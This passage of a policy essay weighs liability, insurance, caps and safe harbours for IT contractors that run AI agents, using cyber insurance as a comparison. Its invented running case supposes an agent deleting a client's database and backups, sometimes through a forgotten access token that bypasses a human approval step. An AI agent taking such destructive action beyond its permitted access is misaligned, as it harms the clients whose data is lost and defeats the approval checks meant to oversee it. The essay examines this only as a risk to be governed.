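Trout uses the term "regulation thesis", from the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, for the idea that insurers can reduce harm as well as pay for it. Two supporters, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argue in a Cato Institute article that government regulators usually know no more than anyone else about the conduct they regulate and do not earn more for regulating it well. An insurer loses money when it misjudges risks, so it has a reason to understand them. Encouraging precedents include Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

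Cyber insurance is a closer comparison for AI agents, and its early record was poor. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and compared their answers with earlier studies. One of those studies examined 235 filings with American regulators and found that 45% of the pricing formulas took no account of the customer's security. Application forms asked only basic questions about technology. Large customers often answered questions by phone instead, and some questions went unanswered.

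Discounts for good security were small. One underwriter said there was nothing like a 10% discount for keeping good logs. Even 10% off the $30,000 premium above would save only $3,000, far less than the cost of a $20,000 precaution. Woods and Moore add that a sensible firm should already have bought any control that pays for itself, since the firm bears losses its insurer does not cover.

Policies also contained few security duties. In one rare case, an insurer refused to pay Cottage Health System, which had left its systems on factory settings and without current security patches, although it had stated otherwise on its application. People in the industry widely thought the customer should have negotiated the security terms out of the policy.

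Woods and Moore blame competition for much of this. Brokers steered customers to the insurers that asked the fewest questions. Brokers also usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they have more reason to negotiate for wider cover than for a lower price with stricter duties. Insurers could have agreed on a common standard, as the payment card companies did, but competition law probably prevented this. The clear success was the help insurers gave after an incident, when they supplied lawyers and technical experts who limited the loss.

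Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect AI insurers to repeat the history of cyber insurance. They report that most cyber insurers still set prices by a customer's revenue and industry, so better security does not lower the premium. An insurer's questionnaire may record that a company uses multi-factor authentication (a second check at login), but not that it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Similarly, a contractor could truthfully answer that an engineer approves deletions while its agent holds a forgotten access token that bypasses the approval step.

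Later evidence is more favourable to insurers. Ransomware, malware that locks data until the victim pays, caused a surge of claims in 2019 and 2020. Woods, in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, argues that these losses ended a period in which lax insurers won the business, and that they made room for insurers that could judge risk. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on certain controls to require, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

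The most recent review of the evidence is Pain and Romanosky's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2026). They cite a 2024 survey in which 76% of companies had increased their security spending to apply for cyber insurance. They also concede that insurers still struggle to tell customers apart by risk, and that nearly a third of respondents to another survey did not know about the free security services in their policies. These concessions are more persuasive than the favorable evidence because the publisher, the Geneva Association, is an insurance industry body. The 76% figure shows only that companies spent more, not that they became more secure, and companies answering a survey have reason to describe themselves as responsible.

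The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because insurers have managed to require a short list of controls that they can check from outside but have done badly at pricing finer differences in how carefully a firm works. This is moderately encouraging for the invented case, since an insurer with access to the contractor's cloud account could check whether the agent's login can delete the backups. It could not easily check how attentively an engineer reviews requests. Until insurers have that access, they rely on impressions. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in a separate survey only a fifth of businesses reported mature controls over autonomous agents.

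Insurance can also make it harder to learn from accidents. Trout describes insurers that supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. After an agent deletes data, the contractor's engineers need those findings to stop it from happening again.

### Strict liability for those who run agents

The simplest of several legal reforms that would try to correct these incentives is strict liability for whoever runs an agent. Gabriel Weil, in Noema, compares developing the most advanced AI systems to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which already carry strict liability under American law. Weil is writing about catastrophes, and a contractor's agent in an order system is much less dangerous. But part of the argument still applies, because a contractor that pays for every accident also has to consider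 whether to run the agent at all.

Strict liability would also spare the client from proving carelessness. Trout points to American workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, which made employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault. Insurers' inspectors and engineers then worked to prevent accidents, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines and workplaces changed in many other ways in those years, so the laws probably explain only part of the drop.

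The main objection to strict liability is that it leaves the cap in place. In the invented case, it would raise the client's average claim from $300,000 under a promise of reasonable care to $500,000, but the precaution would still save the contractor only $7,500 a year. Business clients can also already get strict liability by asking the contractor to promise a result. And strict liability would weaken the client's reason to keep backups unless the law kept a defence for contractors whose clients were careless.

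Legislators have shown little interest in new liability rules for AI. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which aimed to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. According to Tech Policy Press, the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal.

Another possibility is to raise damages to make up for the times injurers escape payment, as in Shavell's model. If the client has a 60% chance of proving carelessness, its damages would rise from $4 million to about $6.7 million ($4 million divided by 0.6). A contractor with a liability cap would never pay that sum, and neither would one with $600,000 in assets.

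### Limits on caps and exclusions

Legislators could instead stop contractors from capping their liability so low. English courts can already strike down an unreasonable cap in standard terms, and California does not let a party limit its liability for gross negligence. A stronger rule might set a minimum for liability caps on data loss and bar contractors from excluding the cost of restoring and re-creating what they destroyed.

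The case for such a rule is strongest for small clients that sign a standard form without reading it. They don't know about the risk, so the price they offer doesn't depend on how careful the contractor is. But no single minimum is right for every contract. The break-even point of $1.33 million comes from one set of assumed costs and probabilities. A minimum at that level would be far too high for a $5,000 website job, and the freelancer would raise the price or turn the work down. A client that keeps good backups would pay for protection it doesn't need.

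### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance is aimed at contractors who couldn't pay for the damage they cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, that person's expected payment is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover at a fair price, the person pays a $5,000 premium, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves the uninsured person $100 and the insured person $500, as long as the insurer can see the improvement.

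If the insurer cannot see how much care a contractor takes, compulsory insurance weakens the contractor's incentive to be careful, because the premium is the same either way and the contractor has less to lose. Requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets may then be better. Either requirement shuts out some poorer firms whose work is worth more than the risk it creates, so the best amount to require is usually less than the full harm a firm could cause.

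The table applies this to the invented contractor, which can raise $600,000 and would buy the same $2 million of cover as before, without a retention. The precaution costs $20,000 a year. The figures assume that the contractor promised a result and that premiums equal the insurer's expected payment.

| Rule | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|
| $500,000 cap, no insurance | $7,500 |
| No cap, no insurance | $9,000 |
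| No cap, compulsory cover at a flat premium | $9,000 |
| No cap, compulsory cover at a premium based on care | $39,000 |

Only the last rule makes the contractor take the precaution. Under that rule, the precaution lowers the insurer's expected payment by $30,000, which the insurer passes on through a lower premium, and it lowers the contractor's own exposure by $9,000. Compulsory cover would not have this effect if the $500,000 cap stayed in place, because the insurer would never owe more than the cap. Weil and Arnold (2025) made the same point about AI developers in comments to a California policy group, objecting to the idea that insurance without liability would make companies bear their own costs.

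Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose mandatory minimum insurance for agents in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, with premiums that depend on each agent's autonomy. They would measure autonomy inside the model, by how rigidly it holds preferences, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. They have not yet tested these measurements. If an agent deletes a client's database, its permissions probably matter more than these traits, because an agent without access to the backups cannot delete them, however persistent it is.

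Trout, of AIUC, also favours a mandate, but only for catastrophic risks from the few companies that develop the most advanced models, ideally through a single insurer that they own together. Trout's framework gives much less support to compulsory insurance for IT contractors. They are numerous, their accidents mostly harm their own customers, and many insurers would compete for their business. Brokers sent cyber insurance customers to the least demanding insurer under the same conditions.

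Price is the remaining obstacle. In the earlier pricing example, uncapped $2 million cover cost $33,333 a year, even for a contractor with only a one in 200 chance of an accident. A freelancer who earns $60,000 could not afford that and would have to leave the business or ignore the law.

### Safe harbours for certified controls

A safe harbour protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets a set standard. For a contractor, the standard might be separate backups, restricted permissions and complete logs, and a certificate would count as proof of reasonable care. This gives contractors a clear target and makes lawsuits cheaper. Zhang and Xu analyse a similar rule for account access, under which a platform must admit certified agents but may block others. In their simulations, this rule worked better than giving either side complete control. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat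 an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the care its makers and users took, which would reward the same controls without requiring a certificate.

The value of a certificate depends on the check behind it. Woods and Moore describe how, after nearly every well-known theft of card data, investigators concluded that the company had not been complying with the payment card industry's security standard. As a result, companies came to doubt that money spent on compliance would protect them. A safe harbour for agents would lose its appeal in the same way if experts could always find a missed requirement after a deletion. If the check were too easy, the contractor would be protected even though the client still had no backup. Standards also go out of date quickly as models change.

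A safe harbour also attracts only firms that would otherwise face substantial liability. A contractor with a $500,000 cap and a 60% chance of losing in court expects to pay $6,000 a year if it takes no precautions, so it would not spend $20,000 on a certificate to avoid that. A contractor with $4 million at stake expects to pay $48,000 a year, so it would buy the certificate. Most IT contracts have already removed liability on that scale.

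### Regulation in advance, or leaving it to contract

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that regulators should set rules in advance, starting with audits, tests and compulsory reports of AI harm. Such rules work even on firms with no money, since a firm can comply whatever its assets. California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers partly follows this approach. It requires them to report risks and safeguards, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it limits financial penalties to $1 million. The law does not regulate a contractor that runs an agent in a client's order system.

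Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation favours liability where victims notice the harm themselves, as a client would within hours if its orders vanished. It favours regulation where harm is hard to see or trace, as with slow corruption of records. Neither approach funds shared safety research. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, a strong supporter of AI liability concedes that it makes developers pay for harm to outsiders but gives them little reason to fund research that also benefits their competitors.

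The case for leaving the matter to contract is strong when the client is large enough to price the risk, demand a restoration test, negotiate the exclusions and ask to see the contractor's policy. Settling the matter by contract also avoids some of the expense of going to court. Shavell estimates that every dollar that reaches a victim through the courts costs at least another dollar in legal and other expenses. The case is weak when the client does not know that the contractor uses an agent, or when most of the loss falls on people outside the contract.

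Waiting for any of these reforms would be a mistake for a small client. It already bears most of the loss, so it gains the most from a backup in an account that the contractor and its agent cannot enter. The backup would cost $5,000 a year and cut the client's expected loss under the $500,000 cap by $60,000, and the client would not need to know how careful the contractor is.
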